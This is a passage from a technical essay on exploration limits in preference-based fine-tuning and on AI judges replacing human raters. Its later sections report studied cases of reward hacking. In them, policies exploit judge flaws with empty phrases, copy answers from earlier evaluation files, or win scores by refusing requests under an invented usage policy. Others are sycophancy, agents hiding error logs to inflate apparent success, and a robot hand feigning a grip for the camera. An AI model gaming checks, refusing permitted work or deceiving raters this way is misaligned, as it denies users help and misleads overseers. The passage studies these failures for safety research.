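Suppose the reference policy produces an excellent response, with reward 1, once in a million samples, and all its other responses have reward 0. At β = 0.05, the best policy gives the excellent response 99.8 percent of the time, so C_cov is about 998,000. Raising β to 0.1 lowers that share to 2.2 percent and C_cov to about 21,600. A strong penalty therefore limits both the number of samples needed and the need for deliberate exploration.

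If the reference policy produces a particular response with probability one in a million, a million samples have a 63 percent chance of containing it, and three million have a 95 percent chance. If generating a response costs a tenth of a cent and labeling it costs a dollar, a million samples cost $1,000 to generate and $1 million to label. Labeling only a thousand of them would reduce the total to $2,000, but generating the samples would still account for $1,000 of that, however well the learner chose which ones to label.

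The learner can use DEPO's uncertainty measure, √(ψᵀM⁻¹ψ), to find which of the million responses are unlike anything raters have seen, although this doesn't identify which one is good. In the earlier example, the measure fell to 0.1 after 99 labels in one direction. If there are ten such directions and the learner requests labels only for pairs with an uncertainty above 0.1, it needs at most 990 labels, whether it samples ten thousand pairs or ten million.

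This works only if the excellent response has different features from the others. If its features resemble those of a familiar mediocre answer, the learner discards it without collecting a label.

### How SpannerSampling works

Foster and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called SpannerSampling. It begins by building a small set of labeled pairs, the spanner, that covers the relevant feature directions:

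1. Take a prompt and sample pairs of responses from the reference policy.
2. Compute each pair's uncertainty, given the pairs labeled so far.
3. When a pair exceeds the threshold, ask for the rewards of its two responses, add it to the spanner, and move on to the next prompt. Discard the other pairs without labeling them.

A second phase fills in directions that the spanner covers poorly but that the learned policy visits:

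4. Fit a linear reward model to all the labels so far.
5. Sample a comparison response from the reference policy. Treat any response as equal to it in reward if the pair's uncertainty is above the threshold.
6. Sample many candidates from the reference policy and accept each with a probability proportional to exp(estimated reward/β), where the reward is relative to the comparison response. The first accepted candidate becomes the second response in the pair.
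7. Ask for the rewards of both responses, add them to the data, and return to step 4.

At the end, the algorithm returns one of the policies from the second phase at random.

Step 5 limits how many candidates step 6 needs. Without it, an overrated response could receive a weight of up to e^(R_max/β), and the algorithm might have to discard a huge number of candidates before accepting one. With the uncertain rewards removed, about C_cov candidates are enough.

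SpannerSampling needs about R_max² · d²/(β · min(ε, β)) labels to come within ε of the best policy, ignoring logarithmic factors. This formula does not contain C_cov. The number of samples is about C_cov · R_max²/β² times the square of the number of labels. With ten features, R_max = 1 and β = ε = 0.05, the algorithm needs about 40,000 labels and, for the one-in-a-million response, about 6 · 10¹⁷ samples. The number of samples therefore grows with C_cov at the same rate as the lower bound, but the other factors are far too large for practical use. Foster and colleagues leave open whether those factors can be reduced.

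The sampling burden also continues after training, because the returned policy filters samples from the reference policy and needs about C_cov of them for every answer. Developers could try to train an ordinary model on the filtered answers, but the guarantee does not cover that model.

### Why a better training objective is not enough

The number of labels XPO needs also doesn't depend on the reference policy's coverage, but nobody knows how to minimize its objective in polynomial time, even for linear-softmax policies. Foster and colleagues show that a better objective would not solve this problem. They call an algorithm proper if every response it sends for scoring comes from a linear-softmax policy. Any method that chooses its next policy by minimizing a loss over that class is proper, including online DPO and methods that add optimism bonuses.

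They prove that no proper algorithm can guarantee both a polynomial number of labels and a polynomial running time, even if the running time is allowed to grow polynomially in e^(1/β). The proof relies on the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time.

The construction turns a logic problem into an exploration problem. The logic problem lists conditions, each requiring several yes-or-no variables to have particular values, and the goal is to satisfy as many as possible. Each condition becomes a response, and each assignment of the variables becomes a setting of the policy's weights. Unless the weights satisfy many of the conditions, the policy nearly always produces a blank response that provides no information. Finding a policy that explores usefully is therefore as hard as solving the logic problem. SpannerSampling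 avoids this difficulty by filtering samples from the reference policy, a procedure that a linear-softmax policy can't reproduce.

This worst-case result rules out a polynomial-time version of XPO that works on every linear-softmax problem, but gradient descent might still find a good exploratory policy on ordinary prompts.

### Exploring one token at a time

A response can be rare even if none of its steps are. Suppose a good response requires 20 choices, and the reference policy makes each one correctly half the time. It then produces the whole response with probability 1 in 1,048,576. The token-level coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the best policy's and the reference policy's probabilities for a single next token, given the text so far. In this example it is 2, while the coefficient for the whole response is about a million.

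The amount of sampling that Foster and colleagues' second algorithm, MTSS, needs grows polynomially with the token-level coefficient. MTSS learns the last position first and works backward. At each position, it collects a small set of informative partial responses and returns to them to try different continuations. A position can be a single token or a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof.

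The exponential saving also requires the best policy to have the linear-softmax form at every token, which does not follow from assuming that form for whole responses. In effect, the features of a partial response must predict how well it can turn out. A combination lock with 20 switches violates this assumption because setting 19 switches correctly earns no more reward than setting none correctly.

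In such cases, heavy computation is again necessary. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that an algorithm that can score only complete responses needs, in the worst case, a number of reward evaluations proportional to the whole-response coefficient. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that even when an approximate reward model scores partial responses, the sampling time can still grow exponentially with the length of the response.

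*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds a similar "base model barrier" for reinforcement learning. Below an error threshold set by the pretrained model, the numbers of samples and reward queries both grow exponentially, whereas in Foster and colleagues' setting the number of reward queries stays small.

### Whether training goes beyond the base model

Tasks with checkable answers are a good place to look for a coverage limit in practice, because a program marks each answer right or wrong and reward-model error can't be mistaken for poor exploration. Researchers usually compare the trained policy with its base model on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

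Training can improve pass@1 but reduce pass@k. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent. Training raises the first rate to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 percent, while average pass@256 falls from 99.7 to 50 percent.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained policies did better than their base models with one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes the model's existing solutions more likely but does not add new ones.

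Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest school-level problems it could solve and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. They also report that the base model would readily have produced the trained policy's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did raise pass@k at every k.

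#### Why hard problems provide no signal

GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, every score equals the average and the problem has no effect on training. With groups of eight and a 1 percent success rate per answer, this happens 92 percent of the time. Online DPO similarly gets no training signal when it compares a poor response with itself.

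*POPE* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model found a correct answer within 32 attempts for fewer than half the problems in a standard training set. Adding easier problems did not solve this, because the model improved on those first and often stalled on the hard ones.

The missing signal explains why rare solutions do not become common, but not why some disappear. Training also makes the policy's answers less varied, which is only part of the explanation. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained policy's sampling temperature until its answers were as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

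#### Replies and newer results

Several later papers dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot add solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on steps the model can already solve lets it build longer solutions it could not produce before. If a problem has six steps and the model gets each right 10 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem once in a million attempts. Raising the accuracy on each step to 90 percent brings the success rate to 53 percent, even if the model never sampled a complete solution during training. As with token-level exploration, this approach requires a way to practice and score the steps separately.

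Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite ProRL (2025) as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can expand the set of problems a model can solve. In each of the three rounds of their own method, they find problems that the model solves rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and continue with reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 across five models by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

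Of 538 test problems that the base models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. However, 38 problems that the base models had solved were no longer solved afterward, so the number of unsolved problems fell by only 188. The experiment shows a way to extend coverage, but because a teacher supplied some of the solutions, it does not show that reinforcement learning can do so alone.

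The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning also varied widely around its average. It lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 73.6 to 55.4 percent. On the 2025 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2 to 36.7 percent, slightly above the score with the teacher's help. Scores before training depend heavily on the setup. In another study, the closely related Qwen3-8B-Base reached 68.3 percent on four years of AIME problems, so some apparent gains in coverage may come from better formatting or from fitting an answer within the length limit.

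That study, by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, is one of the most recent tests. It also combined a base model with its trained version. The hybrid sampled from the base model, except where the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. There, at about 4 percent of positions, it used the trained model's choice. These are the percentages of 120 AIME problems that the 4-billion-parameter models solved:

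| | 1 attempt | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The trained model clearly outperformed the base model up to 64 attempts, but the two were level at 256. The hybrid kept nearly all of the gain at one attempt and did significantly better than the trained model at 256, so accuracy can improve without a loss of coverage. The hybrid's lead over the base model at 256 attempts was not statistically significant, and it has to run both models at every token.

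The training objective matters too. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method raised pass@k above the base model's, even at very large k, in most settings, especially when training did not run too long. In one comparison, the method solved every problem that the base model and a GRPO-trained model could solve, plus three more.

The older pattern still occurs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 2.1 percentage points in pass@1, while its pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. On a 30-problem test, that drop would be one problem. All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about what training adds to the largest models.

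### Exploration with the model's own representations

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) tests a practical method related to SpannerSampling. Like DEPO, the method describes each response by 512 numbers taken from a language model's internal activations. It starts with a large pool of responses to one problem, then repeatedly picks the response whose numbers differ most from those of the responses already picked and sends it to the checker.

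With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this method more than halved the number of checks needed to find a correct answer on several mathematics and programming tasks, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Very small models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their activations are less informative. In a test with generated protein sequences, which used another model's predictions in place of laboratory work, the average number of checks before finding a plausible sequence fell from 240 to 7. The pool must still contain a correct answer, so the method does not reduce the number of samples needed.

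Tuyls and colleagues then added the novelty measure to the reward during training. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the resulting policy solved as many 2024 AIME problems with 80 attempts per problem as a GRPO-trained policy did with 256. With many attempts per problem, the new policy matched or exceeded the base model, while ordinary GRPO fell below it. The new policy's answers were also less probable under the base model than GRPO's were, which suggests that it did more than repeat the base model's most probable solutions.

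Another method steers each new response away from earlier ones as the model writes it, so it doesn't need a large pool of responses. On hard mathematics problems, this method beat ordinary sampling only after more than about 500 attempts, and it required at least one extra pass through the model for every token.

### How pretraining creates coverage

The base model's coverage comes from pretraining, which teaches it to predict the next token. Success is usually measured by cross-entropy, the average of −log π(y | x) over the training text, which can be misleading about rare responses. Suppose every prompt has one correct response. One model gives it a probability of 10 percent on every prompt. Another always gives the correct response on 90 percent of prompts, but gives it a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰ on the rest. Both have a cross-entropy of 2.3. With 100 attempts per prompt, the first model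 almost always succeeds, while the second fails on a tenth of the prompts.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, therefore measure how often a response drawn from the data is at least N times less likely under the model than under the data distribution. In the example with N = 100, this never happens for the first model and happens 10 percent of the time for the second. They prove that this frequency determines how well choosing the best of about N samples can work. They also prove that next-token prediction can reduce this frequency faster than it reduces cross-entropy, and without the same dependence on response length.

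More pretraining does not always improve coverage. In a small experiment on finding paths in graphs, coverage got worse late in training even as the model's average prediction error kept falling. The guarantees also assume that the training text contains good responses to the task. Developers can therefore raise the limit on exploration by changing the training data, as Cai and colleagues did by using a teacher's solutions.

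### What a ceiling could mean

Neither the theory nor the experiments establish a strict ceiling, meaning a good response that no amount of sampling could reach, because language models normally give every text some positive probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Pass@256 also cannot distinguish an impossible solution from a very rare one, because a solution with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt appears in 256 attempts only 0.03 percent of the time.

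The number of samples needed to find a rare response limits exploration, but it depends on the starting model. If better data or a few worked solutions raise the response's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, finding it takes a thousandth as many samples. Feedback on separate steps can reduce the number further when progress on a step is visible before the answer is complete.

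The drop below the base model's pass@k seems to come from current training methods, since novelty rewards, a different objective, and the hybrid of base and trained models all avoided it in at least some tests.

With human raters, it makes sense to generate many samples to save a few labels, because samples cost much less than labels. But when Tuyls and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, choosing the most novel responses no longer helped, probably because incoherent text also looks novel. A program can reject such text with very little compute, while a human rater has to read it.

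## AI judges in place of human raters

The experiments on XPO, DEPO and information-directed exploration all used a model to label new responses. Researchers often do this to make an experiment affordable, as when they use a gold reward model. Developers also train real systems with an AI judge, a language model that compares or scores responses in place of people.

### Fresh samples and fresh judgments

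Online collection with human raters supplies both new responses from the current policy and new human judgments of those responses. An AI judge can label new responses in every round, but it applies a standard formed earlier.

In the three-response example, a reward model that overrates C produces a policy that almost always answers C. If people compare C with A, they prefer C only 38 percent of the time, which soon exposes the error. If the frozen reward model supplies the labels instead, C wins 62 percent of the time, and each new round confirms the error.

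The regret splits accordingly. Let r be the reward people would give, r_judge the judge's reward, and π_opt the best policy under r. Then

regret(π̂) = [J_judge(π_opt) − J_judge(π̂)] + E_opt[r − r_judge] + E_π̂[r_judge − r],

where J_judge is the KL-penalized objective with the judge's reward, and the last two terms are averages over responses from π_opt and π̂. More rounds with the same judge can only help π̂ score better on J_judge, which lowers the first term. In the example, the policy is already optimal for the judge, so more rounds leave its regret at 0.79.

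How much damage the other two terms do depends on the kind of judge:

| Judge | Where its standard comes from | Outputs far from its training data |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | Comparisons of earlier responses | It extrapolates, and no new label corrects it |
| Prompted general-purpose model | Broad pretraining, later training and written instructions | It can assess many unfamiliar responses, but may approve odd text |
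| Proof or code checker | Formal rules or tests | It applies the same rule to any output, but only that rule |

A frozen reward model can still be useful. Dong and colleagues conjecture that reward models generalize better than policies, which would explain why a policy improves when a reward model labels fresh samples for it. But on a standard test, their reward model picked the right response in 99.4 percent of ordinary chat comparisons and only 65.1 percent of hard ones.

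### Online AI feedback

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, tested a prompted language model as a judge at Google DeepMind. At each training step, the current policy wrote two responses to a prompt, the judge chose the better one, and DPO updated the policy. The policy was PaLM 2-XS and the judge was PaLM 2-L, the extra-small and large versions of a 2023 Google model. The judge scored each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The comparison was offline DPO trained on the human labels in existing data sets.

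Three human raters then evaluated the final responses, scoring their quality from 1 to 5:

| Task | Online DPO preferred | Tie | Offline DPO preferred | Quality, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 and 3.57 |

In a four-way comparison on summarization, raters preferred online DPO 58 percent of the time, offline DPO 7 percent, reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human labels 6 percent, and the same method with AI labels 3 percent. The online policy wrote longer responses, but it also scored higher than the others among responses of similar length.

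The online and offline policies differed in whose responses they learned from and in who labeled them. A test with smaller judges helps separate these factors. With PaLM 2-XS as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO 36 percent of the time, according to Google's Gemini Pro. It won 47 percent of the time with the small version as judge and 82 percent with the large one. All three online policies trained on fresh samples, so fresh samples labeled by a weak judge did worse than old human labels.

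Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with a frozen reward model trained on AI labels. This version won less than 30 percent of its comparisons with the version that used the prompted judge. A large model prompted to judge each new response evidently gave better feedback than a reward model trained on AI labels for older responses.

#### The case for AI judges

Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 updates, or 256,000 samples, to visibly change the policy's behavior. At one minute per sample, a person would take about 4,300 hours to label that many. An AI judge makes it practical to label samples in every round, or even at every update.

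Developers can also change an AI judge's standard by editing its instructions. Asking the judge to favor "very short" helpful responses cut their average length from about 120 tokens to 40, although human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.26. Making a similar change to a human data set would require new labels. A frozen judge applies one standard throughout training, whereas Anthropic's pool of raters changed during the project Bai and colleagues describe.

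An AI judge can score responses numerically as well as choose between two. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that numerical scores from AI judges agreed with people more than AI pairwise choices did. The paper's training method, which uses these scores, outperformed online AI feedback in automated evaluations.

### What a checker can and cannot establish

A program that checks proofs or code treats unfamiliar text like any other, but it can miss problems outside what it checks. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the user meant. Similarly, tests cover only the cases someone wrote.

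*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared a rule-based checker of mathematics answers with a blind audit by hand. The two agreed on 195 of 200 responses. In the other five, the policy had given the correct answer without the required box around it.

A policy can also satisfy a checker without doing the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early benchmark runs in which agents repeatedly found the expected answer in files from previous evaluations and copied it. A copied answer would pass any comparison with the reference. Developers can prevent this by isolating the agents, but many tasks, such as giving advice or writing a story, have no checker.

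### How judges fail under training

Tasks with known answers show what happens when an AI judge replaces the checker. In experiments by Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, frozen judges decided whether solutions to grade-school mathematics problems were correct, without seeing the reference answer. These are the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which initially solved 33 percent of held-out problems:

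| Size of the Qwen2.5 judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Held-out problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Larger judges were harder to exploit, but even the largest accepted about three times as many wrong answers as before. It accepted one solution that correctly counted 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave their total as 31 instead of 41.

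Wang also trained policies with the correct answers as the reward. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, while none of the 12 combinations of judge and policy gained more than 4 points on average. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy made no detectable gain even with correct answers, so the judges were not the reason it failed to improve, although the smaller judges did make it worse.

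#### Which flaws a policy finds

Lyu and colleagues studied cruder flaws, such as a judge accepting a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. They predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first from its exposure:

exposure = (responses per step) × (share of responses with the pattern) × (share of those the judge accepts).

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2 percent of responses and that the judge approves 60 percent of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5 percent of responses and that the judge approves 90 percent of the time earns about 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

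The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. This is another case of the coverage problem, in which the flaw is in the judge.

A judge's accuracy on normal answers was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge classified the policy's normal answers with 97.9 percent accuracy, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was 93.3 percent accurate, but a policy exploited that model in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted the answer "{" on 63 percent of problems, while the less accurate one accepted it on 13 percent.

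Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on problems that the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On these problems, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded response in its group, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. Deliberate exploration can also help most on hard problems.

The researchers had to add these patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data because it almost never produced them naturally. The experiments therefore show which flaw a policy exploits first, but not how often ordinary training would find one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a training run in which a policy found such a flaw without added examples. The policy ended up writing phrases such as "Thought process:" with no solution after them, and a 72-billion-parameter judge kept rewarding these phrases even though it had the reference answer.

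#### When a second judge shares the flaw

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard, trained smaller judges on its labels, and then optimized policies against those judges. Judges that gave a score without first reasoning led to severe over-optimization at every size up to 14 billion parameters.

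Judges that also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning did not fully solve the problem. Policies trained against them received high gold scores, but a Llama-3.1-8B policy got its scores by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that prohibited the request, and adding a note that praised the refusal. The researchers found this strategy consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target it, but the judge still failed to detect it.

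The same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons on a newer version of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The coverage gap was thus now in the gold judge, and GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, shared it. Agreement between AI judges is weak evidence of quality when a policy has trained against one of them or a close copy. Short training runs can also fail to reveal the problem, because the gold scores started to rise quickly only after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

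### Helping or retraining the judge

Giving a frozen judge an opposing argument can strengthen it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize its own solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the criticism and judged whether the answer was correct. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent with the judge alone, 74.7 percent with the critic and 77.3 percent with an answer checker. The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker.

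With the judge alone, accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This matters more on tasks without known answers, where developers can't tell when to stop training. But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its criticisms grew long and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length.

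Kenton and colleagues found one advantage to training with the AI judge instead of the checker, a smaller difference between the rewards on training problems and on new ones.

Retraining can give the judge new information, while a critic helps it use what it has already learned. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) optimized a policy against a small judge for a few hundred steps, then collected an expert's written assessments of the policy's latest outputs. They fine-tuned the judge on these assessments, continued training the policy, and repeated the cycle. Stronger Claude models stood in for the expert, so the experiment tests the procedure without new human judgments.

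They measured progress as a share of the improvement that training directly on the expert's scores achieved:

| Task and policy | Frozen judge | Retrained judge | Reduction in expert assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories, Qwen3-8B | 8% | About 80% | Up to 20-fold |
| Short stories, Qwen3-8B, with more assessments | 8% | 100% | 3-fold |
| Research plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 100% | 10-fold |

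The expert's written reasons mattered, because a judge that learned only from the numerical scores matched the expert well after each update, but the policy over-optimized against it again within 200 steps. Updating the judge's instructions instead of its weights recovered at most about 35 percent of the improvement. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

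### Sending selected cases to people

Developers can also let an AI judge label most responses and ask people about the rest. A prompt in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) assigns questions to an AI assistant by default, because the assistant outperforms lay raters on most of them. The prompt sends people the small set on which they clearly do better.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the judge's mistakes after it has labeled a data set:

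1. A language model labels every pair of responses.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and rank the pairs by how strongly its scores support each label.
3. They reverse the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly and have people relabel the next most doubtful pairs.
4. They retrain the reward model on the corrected pairs and on the labels it supports most strongly, then repeat the process.

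On two data sets, having people correct an AI judge matched the accuracy of full human labeling with only 6 to 7 percent of the human work. Policies trained on the resulting labels outperformed policies trained on the fully human-labeled data. But the data sets were fixed, so no policy was adapting to the judge while people corrected it.

People also need to keep checking the judge on new material. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers tuned a judge's prompt until it agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, agreement was 51.9 percent.

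Xu and colleagues' ranking works best when the judge's mistakes conflict with its other labels. If the judge consistently approves the same bad pattern, the reward model learns to approve it too, and those pairs look reliable. To detect major disagreement, Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample of the most reliable-looking pairs, less than 0.1 percent of the data. In online training, people may need to check far more of these pairs, because a successful exploit would appear among the responses the judge scores most highly.

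## When the model learns to exploit raters' mistakes

Human raters can approve bad answers too. In the three-response example, C has a true reward of 0, but suppose it looks so good at a glance that raters judge it as if its reward were 1. Once C starts to appear, they repeat the mistake in every round, as a frozen AI judge would, and at β = 0.05 the policy converges to answering C 97 percent of the time. The reward model fits the raters' judgments perfectly and has no coverage gap, but the policy receives almost no true reward.

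The general argument runs as follows:

1. Repeated collection moves the policy toward the responses that raters choose.
2. Raters make systematic mistakes.
3. The policy can produce responses that trigger those mistakes.
4. Better coverage therefore makes the reward model fit the mistakes more closely, and the policy exploits them.

The regret guarantees for online methods support the claim that the policy moves toward what raters choose. XPO's theorem, for example, bounds how far the policy falls short on whatever reward generates the labels. If that reward reflects how good a response looks to raters, low regret means only that the policy's responses look good to them.

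These premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. At β = 0.2, C stays rare despite the raters' mistake, and the average true reward rises slightly because the policy also shifts from B to A. Serious exploitation requires a weak penalty, a large mistake, or a bad response that is already fairly common.

### Which mistakes average out

Random mistakes by raters do little lasting damage. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. They assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time. Under that assumption, a response that should win 62 percent of its comparisons wins 61 percent, and one that should win 99.3 percent wins 94.4 percent. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to these rates would shrink the corresponding reward gaps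 from 0.5 to 0.45 and from 5 to 2.8, but would never reverse the order of the responses.

Their results are consistent with this. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as error-free labels to equally efficient. Qbert was an exception among the games. Agents trained on human labels never got past its first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing.

When most raters share a mistake, collecting more labels only measures that mistake more precisely. A well-studied case is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when raters' bias toward agreement carries over to the policy. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they pair a response that agrees with the user with one that corrects the user, and take the log-odds that raters prefer the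 agreeing response. If the average over all such pairs is positive, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement. This result assumes unlimited data and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Because the average is over log-odds, the learned reward can favor correction even when raters mistakenly choose agreement most of the time. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth. They choose agreement 54 percent of the time overall, yet the average log-odds are about −0.1. The learned reward favors correction because the strong rejection in one pair outweighs the mild preference in the other nine.

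Optimization then changes the share of agreeing responses by

p(1 − p) · (m_agree − m_correct)/Z,

where p is their share under the reference policy, m_agree and m_correct are the averages of e^(r̂/β) within each group, and Z is the average over both. With a strong penalty, the direction depends on the average rewards. With a weak one, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can decide it. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly vanishes when the reference policy is confident and p(1 − p) is close to zero. That protection also depends on β, however. C starts at one response in a thousand and still takes over at β = 0.05.

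To measure how often reward models score agreement with a false belief above a correction, one study added false beliefs to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement received the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of N responses made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and more truthful on the others.

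They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may hold the false belief. Bai and colleagues collected their repeated rounds of preference data this way, in live conversations. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that shifts in the raters' state are another source of shared bias, which the reward model can learn in the same way.

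### When raters see only part of what happened

Even careful raters make mistakes about what they can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent whose actions have consequences that raters only partly observe. The rater sees a log, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers the run with the higher expected return (total reward) under that belief.

Call a run's true return G and its expected return in the rater's eyes G_obs. The overestimation error is G_obs − G when that is positive and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs when that is positive and zero otherwise. With unlimited comparisons, standard training finds the policy with the highest average G_obs. Compared with a truly optimal policy, it can fail in two ways:

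- **Deceptive inflation:** the average overestimation error is higher, and so is the average G_obs. The policy looks better because raters overrate it more.
- **Overjustification:** the average underestimation error is lower, and so is the average G. The policy gives up true return to prove its worth.

One of their examples produces both. An agent installs a graphics driver, for a reward of 1, and may then try to install a second package called CUDA. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure subtracts 6 and leaves a log that looks exactly as if the agent had stopped after the driver. In the first case below, the CUDA installation succeeds 50 percent of the time, and a rater who sees such a log suspects a hidden failure with probability 50 percent. In the second, these figures are 10 and 90 percent.

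| Agent's behavior | True return, trusting rater | Apparent return, trusting rater | True return, suspicious rater | Apparent return, suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting rater, training selects the agent that hides its errors, which is deceptive inflation. The suspicious rater causes overjustification. The best choice is to stop, but stopping looks to the rater like hiding an error, so training instead selects an installation that will probably fail, because the rater can see the failure.

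Lang and colleagues prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy does not look best. Compared with the truly optimal policy, the policy that looks best has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G, so the gap between the two averages is larger. That gap equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, so the overestimation error must be higher, the underestimation error lower, or both. The result extends to DPO and holds however many labels are added.

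Hiding errors benefits the model only until the rater's suspicion exceeds five in six. Raters who learn between rounds that silent logs usually conceal failures could reach that level, so their error need not stay fixed, although the argument assumes it does. Lang and colleagues show that a perfect reasoner who knew the exact policy would judge its average return correctly. But if raters merely become more suspicious, overjustification may replace deceptive inflation, as in the second case.

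### A robot hand and a game of Pong

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known case, which comes from a project by Christiano and colleagues. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grip from the camera's angle.

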